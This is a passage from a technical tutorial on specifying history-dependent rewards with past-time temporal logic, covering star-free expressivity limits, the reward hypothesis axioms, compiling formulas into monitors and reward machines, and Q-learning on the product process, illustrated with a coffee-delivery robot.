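The formula doesn't have to count because each letter shows where in the cycle the robot is. The same holds for any fixed cycle of letters that is not a shorter block repeated. Past LTL cannot express (aa)\*, the set of even-length strings of a's, because the two halves of the block aa are identical.

Past LTL cannot express a reward for **every second delivery**. If the block is one delivery and x and z are empty, a run of n deliveries earns a reward at its last step only when n is even. One more delivery always changes the verdict, so no n meets the condition for a Past LTL formula.

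**A total of exactly 16.** Knorozova and Ronca consider a list of zeros and ones that should add up to 16. Repeating a block of zeros never changes the total, and 17 copies of any other block add up to more than 16, so n = 17 works. If each one stands for a delivery, Past LTL can express "at least one delivery" as `P deliver`, "at least two" as `P(deliver and Y P deliver)`, and so on. "Exactly 16" is then "at least 16 and not at least 17". This formula is long, and any formula for the pattern must nest its operators at least 16 deep, because 16 repetitions are not enough for the verdict to settle.

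The pattern "the total is divisible by 7" is regular, since seven states are enough to track the remainder, but it isn't star-free. If the block is a single 1, then for any n the designer can choose x so that the total is divisible by 7 after n copies of the block but not after n + 1.

The test applies only to regular languages. For example, the set of strings of a's and b's in which no block occurs three times in a row passes the test with n = 3, but no finite automaton accepts it.

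Operators with built-in counters can shorten the long formulas. *The Transformation Logics* (Ronca, 2023) defines a threshold counter that becomes true once an event has occurred n times. In the paper's example, an agent earns a reward for its first successful delivery, which requires at least 30 units of stone and 115 of iron. The agent already has 13 units of iron. The published definition of this reward mistakenly requires that no delivery has succeeded up to and including the present step, so it rewards attempts made with too little material and never rewards the success. The intended condition is `success and not Y P success`.

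If episodes have a maximum length, Past LTL can in principle express any pattern, because every finite language is star-free. For example, if a robot makes at most ten deliveries per episode, the designer can reward every second delivery by listing the five cases: the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and tenth. The list grows with the limit, whereas an automaton that tracks whether the count is odd or even always needs only two states.

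### A goal cell on a grid

In Knorozova and Ronca's grid example, the agent is rewarded for reaching a goal cell, and the history contains only its moves. Whether Past LTL can express this reward depends on the edges of the grid.

Suppose first that the grid has walls and that an agent moving into a wall stays where it is. Knorozova and Ronca state that the language is then star-free. To see why, consider only the columns, and two agents that make the same moves from different columns. The agent that starts further left can catch up with the other at a wall but can never overtake it. Every move, and therefore every block of moves, preserves their left-to-right order.

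Suppose a block is repeated, and its first repetition takes the agent from column c to a column further right. The second repetition then starts further right than the first did, so it cannot end further left than the first did. The same holds for each later repetition, so the agent's end column never moves back to the left, and on a grid with w columns it stops changing after at most w − 1 repetitions. With five columns, for example, the block "right, right, left" takes an agent from column 1 to column 2, then to 3, then to 4. Every later repetition also ends at 4, because the second "right" runs into the wall. The same argument works for leftward movement and for rows.

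The coffee robot's memory is a small case of this. In a corridor with two cells, an agent that starts on the left is in the right-hand cell exactly when `not left S right` is true, which is the open-order formula with other event names. The rule is still star-free if each request needs its own delivery and the office accepts at most five open orders. The number of open orders is then like a position in a longer corridor, with cells numbered 0 to 5 and a wall at each end. A request moves it one cell to the right, and a delivery moves it one cell to the left.

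If the grid wraps around, so that moving right from the last column leads to the first, moves no longer preserve the order of the columns. With seven columns, "right" takes the agent through a cycle of seven states, and the agent is in the goal column exactly when its net number of moves right has a certain remainder modulo 7. The reward is therefore regular but not star-free.

On an infinite grid, the reward for reaching a goal isn't even regular. Suppose an automaton with N states could track it. Among the N + 1 histories with 0, 1, 2, …, N moves to the right, two must leave the automaton in the same state. Adding the same further moves to both can bring one agent to the goal but not the other, yet the automaton would reward both or neither. For the same reason, a finite automaton can't track a coffee queue with no maximum length.

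A neutral event is an input that can occur any number of times, anywhere in the history, without changing the verdict, such as a step at which the agent stays where it is. Papers call it an identity element. Knorozova and Ronca give several examples, including the number 0 in a sum and, for the formula `p S q`, a step at which only p holds. For the coffee robot, an empty step is neutral for "an order is open" but not for "the robot earns a reward now", because an empty step after a rewarded delivery earns nothing. The rule `deliver and Y request` has no neutral event, since any step inserted between the request and the delivery can change the verdict. Neutral events are important in results about which patterns recurrent networks can represent.

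### Patterns that need fewer operators

Some star-free patterns can be expressed in weaker fragments of Past LTL. These fragments matter because certain transformers can recognize exactly the patterns they express. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) studies formulas whose only temporal operator is P. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) adds Y.

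Both papers exclude the present step from P and evaluate each formula at an extra step just after the history ends. The table follows their convention.

| Operators | Condition on the smallest automaton | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | Its state depends only on the last few steps | The last event was a delivery | The first event was a request |
| P | It never returns to a state it has left | The first event was a request | The last event was a delivery |
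| P and Y | It lacks the pattern described below | Strict alternation without idle steps | An order is open |
| S | It never counts in cycles | An order is open | Every second delivery |

An automaton that never returns to a state it has left is called partially ordered, because its states have an order in which it can only stay put or move forwards. The automaton for "exactly 16 deliveries" is partially ordered. It has 18 states, one for each count from 0 to 16 and one for "too many", and the count never goes down, so P alone can express this pattern. The open-order automaton has only two states but returns to each of them repeatedly, so P is not enough.

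P and Y together are not enough either. Li and Cotterell's 2026 paper shows that these two operators cannot express a language exactly when its smallest automaton has two different states, each reachable from the other, and some non-empty block that leaves both unchanged. In the coffee example, a request leads from "closed" to "open", a delivery leads back, and an empty step changes neither, so the rule needs S.

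Li and Cotterell (2025) prove that P alone is exactly as expressive as a first-order logic that looks only backwards and can refer to only two steps at a time. The coffee rule relates three steps: the request, the delivery that earns the reward, and any earlier delivery in between.

Idle steps can move a pattern from one class to another. If the robot picks up or drops off at every step, P and Y can express strict alternation. The block "pick-up, drop-off" leaves an empty-handed robot empty-handed, but if the robot is already carrying something, the extra pick-up breaks the rule. If the robot may also do nothing for a step, P and Y can no longer express strict alternation, because an idle step leaves both the empty-handed and the carrying state unchanged, which completes the forbidden pattern. The same reasoning applies to every pattern with a neutral event, which is an event that leaves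 every state of the smallest automaton unchanged. The forbidden pattern then occurs whenever two different states lead to each other. For patterns with a neutral event, P and Y together can express only what P can express alone.

### Options beyond star-free languages

A designer whose rule fails the repetition test can sometimes fix it by adding an event. Ronca describes an agent that reports every minute whether it has just completed a task, and asks whether it has done so at least once on every past day. From these reports alone, the rule must count minutes modulo 1,440 to know when a day ends. If the event detector also reports midnight, a Past LTL formula is enough:

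`H(midnight → Y(not midnight S task))`.

The formula checks at each midnight that the agent has completed the task since the midnight before. (The detector should not report a midnight at the very first step.)

Gretton's everyday example of counting is a traffic light that stays red for a fixed number of steps, then green, then orange. Whether this pattern requires counting also depends on which events the history includes. If the history includes the colours, the cycle is star-free, because red, red, red, green, green, orange is not a shorter block repeated. Counting is necessary only if the history leaves out the colours.

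Where no such event is available, the designer can add modular predicates, which Alsmann and colleagues write as MOD. A modular predicate is true when the number of the current step leaves a given remainder after division by m. With these predicates, Past LTL can express the daily task and (aa)\*. But they depend on the step number, not the number of events, so they cannot identify every second delivery if the robot may idle between deliveries. Past LTL with modular predicates can express only languages that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can recognise, and such circuits cannot compute whether a string has an even number of ones.

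Counting events in cycles requires a different kind of operator. Ronca starts with an operator that stores one bit and can set, clear or keep it, and proves that this operator gives exactly the star-free languages. Adding an operator that counts modulo 2 gives a larger class of languages, and adding operators for 3 and each subsequent prime enlarges it further. All of these operators together still cannot express every regular language. For example, suppose the only reports from a bicycle race are of the form "the rider in position 3 has overtaken the one ahead". Tracking the full ranking of five or more riders then requires operators based on more complicated groups of permutations.

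Other formalisms can express every regular language. One is linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which includes regular expressions and is the language Brafman and colleagues prefer. Gretton gives $FLTL the power of regular expressions by replacing its single reward symbol with several numbered ones. The planner's basic operation, updating a formula after each step, keeps the same time complexity. With a reward machine, the designer builds the automaton directly instead of writing a formula, as Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do It for HER*. For "every second delivery", the designer writes down the two states "even" and "odd" from the table above.

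Ronca warns that supporting all regular languages from the start may require unnecessary computation. This matters most when a tool must reason about formulas or evaluate long histories in parallel. An agent that already has the automaton needs only one table look-up per step, whichever class the rule belongs to.

Some rules define languages that are not regular. Alsmann and colleagues describe a logic with counting operators that compare how often different events have occurred. It can express "as many deliveries as requests so far" as `#request − #deliver = 0`, where # counts the steps so far at which an event occurred. No finite automaton can track this condition, because the difference has no upper limit. A counter can, and the number of bits it needs grows only with the logarithm of the history's length.

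First-order extensions address a separate limitation, which is that events in Past LTL are only true or false. Olivieri and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must be within a distance r of an object with the identifier H123 and a weight below 10. In ordinary temporal logic, somebody has to program a detector for that combination. In their logic the condition itself can appear in the formula, as

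(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² and i = "H123" and weight < 10,

and a general-purpose solver evaluates it. Their logic uses future operators, and the part that they recommend for rewards translates into finite automata. In that part, the extension makes individual events richer but doesn't add new ways of ordering them, so "every second delivery of H123" remains out of reach.

### Goals that concern more than one history

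All these languages assign a reward to each history, and the agent maximises the expected total. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that every goal fits this form. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) work out what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over finite histories, because the same policy can produce different histories in an uncertain environment.

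Their starting point is a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. A ranking corresponds to the expected value of some number u(h) assigned to each history h if and only if it satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, though they may be equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, never changes which is better.
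- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

When the axioms hold, a history-dependent reward can express the goal. Let u(h) be the value of a history h. Each time a step t extends h, the designer gives the agent a reward of u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the value of the whole history minus the value of the empty one. Bowling and colleagues note that computing them may require remembering the whole history, so a goal can satisfy all four axioms and still have no finite monitor.

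A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth axiom. For any first step t, putting t before two alternatives A and B must multiply the difference in their value by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, so t can shrink the difference but not reverse it. The coffee rule violates this axiom. When a delivery incurs a penalty of 0.5, delivering is better than doing nothing if someone has asked for coffee, but worse if nobody has.

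In 2021, Abel and colleagues found two kinds of goal that rewards on the current state cannot express. In the first, an agent moves between two states and must take a different action in each, but either assignment of actions to states is acceptable. Bowling and colleagues show that this goal violates the fifth axiom. A reward with memory can express it by penalising the agent for repeating in one state the action it took in the other. The second kind of goal distinguishes two policies that differ only in a state neither of them ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that the policies produce identical histories, so a preference about outcomes cannot distinguish them. That answer is fair if only outcomes matter, but a designer who cares how a robot would behave in a fire that never breaks out during training has to check this by other means.

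Limits on the share of runs that succeed are a harder case, because they violate independence. In Bowling and colleagues' example, an agent chooses L or R twice. Its main reward is 1 if the second choice is L and 0 otherwise. A second reward is 1 for the history RR and −1 for any other, and its average must be at least 0, so at least half of all runs must be RR.

| Option | Share of RR | Average main reward | Within the limit? |
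|---|---|---|---|
| A: half RL, half RR | 50% | 0.5 | yes |
| B: always LL | 0% | 1 | no |
| Half A, half RR | 75% | 0.25 | yes |
| Half B, half RR | 50% | 0.5 | yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. But an equal mix of B and RR is better than an equal mix of A and RR. No reward assigned to single histories can reproduce this reversal, because mixing in RR adds the same amount to both expected rewards.

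The goal also violates continuity, but the paper's example doesn't show this because it treats RR as breaking the limit, which contradicts the paper's reward table. Always choosing LR is a valid counterexample. Mixing any amount of it into A breaks the limit, so no mixture of the two is exactly as good as an acceptable option with a main reward of 0.

Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained goals don't always fit their notion of a goal. One could equally conclude that the axioms are too strict for some legitimate requirements. For example, a company may insist that 99 out of 100 runs end without a spill. A Past LTL formula can identify the runs with a spill, but the training method has to limit their share through a separate constraint.

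Limits on variance raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent receives a random first reward of 0 or 1 and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. If the designer subtracts more than 2 points per unit of variance, the second policy is better, but it requires the agent to remember the first reward. Bowling and colleagues say that adding this information to the state solves the problem.

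That works for this example, where rewarding only histories with a total of 1 produces the desired behaviour, but not for the goal in general. If the score is the average total minus 3 times the variance, a certain total of 0 scores 0 and a certain 2 scores 2. An even chance of 0 or 2 has an average of 1 and a variance of 1, so it scores −2. The gamble therefore ranks below a certain 0, even though a certain 2 ranks above a certain 0. Rewards on single histories cannot produce this ranking, because they would put the gamble's value halfway between the values of its two outcomes, and so above the value of a certain 0.

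## Turning the formula into a memory

A program that checks a Past LTL formula directly from its definition has to reread the whole, growing history at every step. A monitor instead stores a small, fixed amount of information (one bit for the coffee rule) and updates it at each step.

### One step back is enough

By definition, φ S ψ is true at step n if ψ was true at some step m ≤ n and φ has been true at every step after m up to n. Suppose first that m = n. Then ψ is true now, and there are no later steps at which φ has to hold. If m is earlier than n, φ must be true now. The rest of the condition is that ψ was true at m and φ at every step after m up to n − 1, which is exactly what φ S ψ means at step n − 1. Therefore

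φ S ψ = ψ or (φ and Y(φ S ψ)).

The right-hand side needs only the present values of φ and ψ and one value from the previous step. A program that stores that value can discard the rest of the history. At step 1 there is no previous step, so the stored value starts as false.

Similarly, P φ is true if φ is true now or P φ was true one step ago. For H, Bacchus and colleagues (1997) give the rule `φ and Y H φ`. Since Y is false at step 1, this rule, read literally, makes H φ false there and at every later step. To avoid this, the program has to initialize the bit for H φ to true or replace H φ with `not P not φ`.

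*Planning for Temporally Extended Goals in Pure-Past Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) uses the identity for S to evaluate formulas of any shape. The program stores one bit for each subformula of the form Y φ and one for the previous value of each φ S ψ. All bits start as false. At each step, the program does the following:

1. Read the current events from the event detector.
2. Compute the value of every subformula, from the innermost outwards, taking values for the previous step from the stored bits.
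3. Pay the reward if the whole formula is true.
4. Replace the stored bits with the values for this step.

The values are correct by induction. The detector supplies the values of single events, and "not", "and" and "or" give correct results when their parts are correct. Y φ copies a value that was correct one step earlier, and the identity gives the correct value of φ S ψ. The work at each step is proportional to the length of the formula, however long the history is.

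### One bit for the coffee rule

The number of bits is at most the number of temporal operators, and it can be smaller. In `deliver and Y(not deliver S request)`, the previous value of the "since" is also the value of the Y subformula, so one bit serves both operators. If m is that bit, the whole monitor is

new m = request or (not deliver and old m),
reward = 1 if deliver is true and old m is true, otherwise 0.

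| Step | Event | Old m | Reward | New m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | deliver | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | deliver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | request | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | deliver | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A request sets the bit m, a delivery without a request clears it, and a step with neither leaves it unchanged. This makes m a flip-flop, which some recurrent networks can implement with a single neuron. The program must compute the reward before it updates m. Updating m first would be the same mistake as leaving the Y out of the formula, and the robot would earn nothing on this history.

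### A formula with three bits

Bacchus and colleagues require that the stored bits, together with the current events, determine both the reward and the bits' own next values. For `deliver and YY request`, the bit `YY request` is enough to determine the reward. But its next value depends on whether a request happened one step ago, so the program must also store `Y request`.

Their larger example is the formula `P(p S (q or Y r))`, which needs three bits under their method:

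- t₁ = `Y P(p S (q or Y r))`
- t₂ = `Y(p S (q or Y r))`
- t₃ = `Y r`

Expanding P and then S with the identities turns the formula into

q or t₃ or (p and t₂) or t₁.

The new t₁ is the value of this whole expression. The new t₂ is `q or t₃ or (p and t₂)`, and the new t₃ is r. On the history {r}, {p}, {}, the monitor works as follows.

| Step | Events | Old t₁, t₂, t₃ | Formula | New t₁, t₂, t₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
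| 1 | r | 0, 0, 0 | false | 0, 0, 1 |
| 2 | p | 0, 0, 1 | true | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | none | 1, 1, 0 | true | 1, 0, 0 |

Three bits are more than this pattern needs. As soon as `q or Y r` is true, the "since" is true, and P keeps the whole formula true from then on. So p makes no difference, and the formula is true exactly when q holds now or when q or r held at some earlier step. One bit recording whether q or r has happened is therefore enough. Bacchus and colleagues do not claim that their method finds the smallest number of bits.

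### The product process

The product process combines the environment and the monitor into one decision process. Its states are pairs (s, m), where s is a state of the environment and m is the content of the memory. Suppose the agent takes action a in (s, m) and the environment moves to s′. The event detector reports the set of events L(s, a, s′), and the monitor uses it to compute the reward and the new memory m′. Let δ be the monitor's update rule. The transition probabilities are

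P′((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = P(s′ | s, a) if m′ = δ(m, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The reward depends only on the current pair, the action, and the next state. Averaging over the next state gives an ordinary reward function of the current pair and action, so the product process is a Markov decision process.

An optimal policy for the product process is also optimal for the original problem with its history-dependent reward. To use it, the agent runs the monitor on the history so far and takes the action the policy assigns to the current pair. Thiébaux and colleagues prove that the two policies have equal value. *Temporal Logic Monitoring Rewards via Transducers* (De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues, 2020) also states the converse, that every policy for the original problem has an equivalent in the product.

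The history determines the monitor's memory, so every sequence of environment states and actions corresponds to exactly one sequence in the product. The two sequences have the same probability because the monitor adds no randomness, and the same rewards because it evaluates the formula correctly. Matching policies therefore have the same expected discounted reward. The product is an ordinary Markov decision process, so no policy that uses the whole history can beat the best policy that uses only the current product state. No policy for the original problem can beat it either, because that policy would have an equally good counterpart in the product.

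For the coffee robot, the product has two copies of each environment state, one with an order open and one without. In an office with a thousand states, a planner has to choose an action for each of two thousand product states instead of for every possible history. When the robot is beside the machine, it can brew a cup if m = 1 and wait if m = 0. A learning algorithm doesn't have to build the product in advance, because it can run the monitor alongside the environment.

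The construction also works when the environment itself depends on the past. Bacchus and colleagues allow Past LTL formulas in the description of each action's effects. For example, a coffee machine might be more likely to jam if nobody has cleaned it since the last jam. The monitor then stores the bits for that formula too, and the transitions become Markovian again.

### Working backwards with regression

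A program can also work backward from the present to find what must have been true one step earlier. Thiébaux and colleagues call the result the regression of a formula. If L is the set of events at the current step, the regression Reg(φ, L) is a formula that was true at the previous step exactly when φ is true now.

| Formula | Regression through L |
|---|---|
| an event | true if the event is in L, otherwise false |
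| not φ | not Reg(φ, L) |
| φ and ψ | Reg(φ, L) and Reg(ψ, L) |
| Y φ | φ |
| φ S ψ | Reg(ψ, L) or (Reg(φ, L) and (φ S ψ)) |

In the eight-step coffee history, regressing the reward formula through the delivery at step 3 leaves `not deliver S request`, so the robot earns the reward if an order was open at step 2. Regressing this through the empty step 2 gives the same formula, and the request at step 1 makes it true. For the delivery at step 4, the program again starts with `not deliver S request`, but regressing it through the delivery at step 3 gives "false", so the robot earns nothing at step 4, whatever happened before step 3.

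### Three ways to build the product

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove proposed three methods for building the product automatically. All three rely on the identity for S but differ in how much history they keep and when they discard it.

The simplest method, from Bacchus and colleagues' 1996 paper, labels each product state with every subformula that is true of the history so far. It starts from the initial state and generates successors one by one. To decide whether a subformula belongs in a successor's label, it regresses the subformula through the successor and checks the result against the previous state's label. The method often creates many states that differ only in irrelevant details.

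The same paper gives a second method, meant to produce the smallest possible product. Before generating any product states, it finds the subformulas that can still affect the reward from each environment state. It starts with the reward formulas, regresses them through each state, and passes the results back to that state's predecessors until each state's list of subformulas stops growing. Thiébaux and colleagues give the example of a reward for `q and YY p` in a small environment with a dead end where p is true and q can never become true. No reward is possible there, so the minimal method doesn't record when p was true, although the simple method still does. The preparation can take exponential space and an exponential number of passes through the states.

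The 1997 method adds the stored bits to the environment's variables and never lists the product states. A planner then represents its policy as a decision tree or a similar diagram, which tests a variable only where it matters. Bacchus and colleagues give the example of a reward for delivering an item within five steps of an order. In bad weather, any delivery may be too risky, so the policy can ignore when the order was made. The minimal method has to keep that information, because its product must give the correct reward under every policy, including bad ones.

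### When each method is fast

Thiébaux and colleagues implemented all three methods in a single planner, along with their own method for the future language $FLTL. That method creates product states only when the planner reaches them. They tested the methods on random environments and on four hand-designed ones with n propositions each. The table gives results for the hand-designed environments with n up to 12 and leaves out the simple method, which was often ten times slower than the minimal one.

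| What earns the reward | Growth of the smallest product | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All n propositions true together for the first time | constant factor | structured, with a search for reachable states | minimal |
| p₁, p₂, …, pₙ in sequence from the start | proportional to n | $FLTL | structured |
| Some pᵢ directly followed by pᵢ₊₁ | polynomial in n | structured | $FLTL |
| All n propositions true n steps ago | 2ⁿ | structured | minimal |

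The structured method was nearly always the fastest until it ran out of memory, which happened in the last case for larger n. It did badly on long sequences because splitting the formula into subformulas loses the order of events, which the planner then has to reconstruct. The type of reward mattered much more than the structure or randomness of the environment.

How a formula was written also affected speed. "All n propositions were true n steps ago" can be written with n copies of Y before the whole conjunction or before each proposition. The two formulas are equivalent, but the longer one has n times as many temporal subformulas, and it slowed every method down. With ten propositions, a monitor that stores one bit per Y needs 10 bits for the short version and 100 for the long one.

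For rewards that combine a trigger and a goal, such as `deliver and YYY request`, the best method depended on whether the trigger or the goal was rare. The past methods did well when the goal was impossible, because they did not need to distinguish histories. $FLTL did better when the trigger was impossible, because it never started tracking the goal. Thiébaux and colleagues recommend the structured method when the goal is unlikely or hard to achieve, and $FLTL when the trigger is.

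They also tried a more realistic problem, in which an elevator earns a reward of 50 the first time it serves each passenger. The structured method was fastest on small problems but soon ran out of memory, and $FLTL eventually became the fastest. The minimal method produced the same number of states as the simple one. Both kept separate states for the same set of served passengers, depending on who had just been served. Each problem size had only one random test case, so the exact point at which $FLTL overtook the others means little. The computers had at most 1 GB of memory. Today's machines could handle larger problems, but exponential growth would still exhaust their memory.

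### How large the memory can get

A monitor with k bits has at most 2ᵏ memory states, and some patterns need all of them. Suppose the robot earns a reward for a delivery exactly k steps after a request. The monitor must remember which of the last k steps had a request. If two histories differ at any of those steps, suppose both continue with nothing happening until the robot delivers exactly k steps after that point. Only one history earns the reward, so the two need different memory states. For k = 20, the monitor needs 1,048,576 states.

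A similar reward, for a delivery within k steps of a request, needs far less memory. The bit-by-bit method again stores k bits for `Y request or YY request or …`, but only the most recent request matters, so the monitor can instead store the number of steps since that request, or "too long ago". This requires k + 1 memory states, or 21 for k = 20. Standard algorithms for minimising automata find this saving by merging states that give the same rewards on every possible future.

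The size of the automaton also depends on whether the designer writes a past or a future formula. In the worst case, the number of states is exponential in the formula's length n for a past formula, and doubly exponential, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ, for a future formula on finite traces. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) states both bounds. *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2019) gives a double exponential for past formulas too, but the count of stored bits shows that a single exponential is enough.

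The difference arises because the value of a past formula is already settled at each step. A monitor needs to store only which subformulas were true, and n subformulas have at most 2ⁿ combinations of values. With a future formula, the events so far may leave several sets of requirements for later events, and meeting any one set would make the formula true. The automaton has to track every set that remains possible. There can be 2ⁿ such sets, and therefore 2 to the power 2ⁿ collections of them.

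De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues give an example in which the double exponential is unavoidable. An agent performs blocks of n actions and marks the end of each one. After a command, it earns a reward for repeating any block it has performed before. With two possible actions, there are 2ⁿ possible blocks, and the monitor must remember which of them have occurred, so there are 65,536 possible memories for blocks of four actions and more than four billion for blocks of five. The length of the future formula for this rule grows only in proportion to n².

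Writing the rule in Past LTL wouldn't shrink this memory. A formula with k temporal operators needs at most k bits, so any past formula for the rule must have at least about 2ⁿ temporal operators. The designer could at least anticipate the size of the memory from the formula's length. De Giacomo, Di Stasio and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pure-Past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* that the designer must write the property in past form from the start to benefit from the smaller automata, because translating between the two forms takes a lot of computation.

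Past monitors are also useful for conditions on infinite runs. If requests and deliveries never coincide, "a delivery eventually follows every request" is true of an infinite run exactly when m = 0 infinitely often. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) cites the more general result that every LTL formula is equivalent to a combination of conditions, each of which holds when some past formula is true infinitely often or at every step from some point on.

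The number of memory states matters most when a program has to list them or learn a separate value for each. A monitor that runs beside the agent stores only the current bits, so it can easily track twenty of them, even though they have about a million combinations.

### Writing the monitor as a reward machine

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs a reward at each step. Camacho and colleagues propose it as a common format for rewards that designers write in different languages, so one learning algorithm can handle them all. The coffee monitor becomes a machine with two states, and each table entry gives the next state and the reward.

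| State | Nothing | Request | Delivery | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closed (m = 0) | closed, 0 | open, 0 | closed, 0 | open, 0 |
| open (m = 1) | open, 0 | open, 0 | closed, 1 | open, 1 |

To build such a machine from a pair (φ, r), Camacho and colleagues first construct an automaton that accepts exactly the histories on which φ is true. They then add a reward of r to every transition that leads to an accepting state. Their definition also allows a transition to output a reward function of the state and action, but fixed numbers are enough for a list of formulas and amounts.

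For the coffee formula, the accepting automaton has more states than the table above. It needs separate states for "closed, and the last delivery earned a reward" and "closed, and the last step earned nothing". If requests and deliveries can coincide, it also needs two versions of "open". Once the rewards are on the transitions, the two versions of each state behave identically from then on, and the program can merge them. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues note that a machine with rewards on transitions never needs more states than one with rewards on states, and sometimes needs fewer.

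Rewards on transitions would also have helped with the elevator. The past methods attached each reward to a state, so they created extra states to record who had just been served. Since a served passenger stays served, comparing the environment's state before and after a step shows who has earned a reward, and the monitor wouldn't need any memory for this.

### Several formulas in one machine

When a reward consists of several pairs, the simplest method is to run one automaton for each formula and add the rewards. A state of the combined machine lists the current state of every automaton, so if the automata have m₁, m₂, …, mₖ states, the combined machine has at most m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ. Tracking separate coffee orders for ten people takes ten bits, or 1,024 memory states. No machine can use fewer, because any two different combinations of open orders lead to different rewards for some sequence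 of future events.

Formulas that depend on the same past can share their bits. For example, the designer might reward each delivery that answers an open order and penalise every other delivery:

- (`deliver and Y(not deliver S request)`, 1)
- (`deliver and not Y(not deliver S request)`, −0.5)

Both formulas use the same bit m. The two-state machine above handles both if a delivery in the state "closed" earns −0.5.

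The machine can be made even smaller when only the total reward matters. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues add the rewards first and then minimise the combined machine. Their example has n rules, and rule i gives a reward of 1 at step i if pᵢ is the only true proposition. Each separate automaton has to count up to its own step, and multiplying their sizes gives at least n! combinations, or more than 3.6 million for ten rules. A single counter shared by all the rules needs only about n + 1 states. In practice the gap is smaller, because the separate counters advance together, so most combinations never occur and a program that generates only reachable states doesn't create them.

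Experiments by Thiébaux and colleagues show that minimising for each formula separately can miss such savings. They gave n formulas of the form `Y pᵢ` the same reward. The supposedly minimal past method produced a product whose size, relative to the environment, grew in proportion to n, while $FLTL never needed more than three times the number of environment states. The past method kept histories apart according to which formula was true, even when their future rewards were identical. Merging these histories means the machine no longer records which rule produced a reward, so a designer who wants to debug the rules should log their values separately.

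A machine can also show whether a reward is still possible. De Giacomo, Favorito and colleagues distinguish four conditions, based on whether a formula is true or false now and whether its value can still change. A program can find the permanent cases by checking which automaton states are reachable from the current one. Giving each condition its own reward requires no additional states. If a reward is given only for the first delivery ever, `deliver and not Y P deliver`, the formula is permanently false from the step after that delivery. If this is the only reward, the designer can end the episode there. Under the rule that rewards the first delivery after each request, the formula's value never becomes permanent, because another request can always arrive.

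## Training an agent with the memory attached

Adding the monitor's bit to the coffee robot's state makes its task an ordinary Markov decision process, so standard learning algorithms apply. Training can still go wrong if rewards are so rare that the agent has nothing to learn from, or if the event detector passes wrong events to the monitor.

### The monitor beside the environment

The safest arrangement is to run the monitor as a separate program beside the environment and have it pass the reward and the monitor's memory to the agent at each step. Even if the policy is a large neural network that nobody fully understands, the memory follows the formula exactly on histories of any length, and the designer can read it at any time. An agent that doesn't see the memory has to reconstruct it from its own observations, with no guarantee that the reconstruction is correct.

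The agent doesn't need to observe the events themselves. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot must give each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and must not serve alcohol to minors. The monitor tracks each guest's identity, age and items received, while the robot observes only where the items and people are. The monitor gives the robot an extra reward and the current stage of each formula. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that learning under the history-dependent reward then reduces to learning on the product process, and note that the result also holds for Past LTL.

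Nobody has to model how the two sets of features are related. But the stage of a formula doesn't indicate a guest's age, so the robot can avoid serving alcohol to minors only if something in its own state, such as where a guest is standing, correlates with age.

### One update on the product process

Q-learning on the product process keeps an estimate Q(s, m, a) for each environment state s, memory m and action a. Suppose action a leads from (s, m) to (s′, m′) with reward r. The update is

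Q(s, m, a) ← Q(s, m, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, m′, a′) − Q(s, m, a)],

where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves.

Suppose the coffee robot gets a reward of 1 for a delivery that fills an open order and −0.5 for any other delivery. All estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot is at the desk with a cup, an order is open (m = 1), and it hands the cup over. The monitor gives a reward of 1 and resets m to 0, so the estimate for this action with m = 1 rises from 0 to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The estimate for handing over a cup with m = 0 is a separate entry and stays at 0.

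On a later trip, the robot steps from the corridor to the desk with a cup and m = 1. This step earns no reward, but it leads to a pair whose best action now has an estimate of 0.5, so the estimate for the step becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. Over many trips, the value spreads back along the route to the coffee machine.

### One experience, many updates

Handing over a cup takes the robot from s to s′ whether or not an order is open. Only the reward and the next memory depend on m. The program has the reward machine, so it can work out what the reward and next memory would have been for every memory state and update all the estimates at once.

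| Memory before | Reward | Memory after | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | 1 | closed | 0 | 0.5 |
| closed | −0.5 | closed | 0 | −0.25 |

The robot has also learned from one successful delivery that it should not deliver when nobody has asked. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced this method in 2018 as QRM, short for "Q-learning for reward machines". It still converges to an optimal policy when the estimates are stored in a table.

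The method relies on Q-learning's ability to learn from experiences that its current policy did not produce. Methods that learn only from the current policy's behaviour cannot use these artificial experiences as directly. The number of updates per step grows with the size of the memory. If the monitor tracks separate orders for ten people, each step produces 1,024 updates, although a program could use only a random sample of them.

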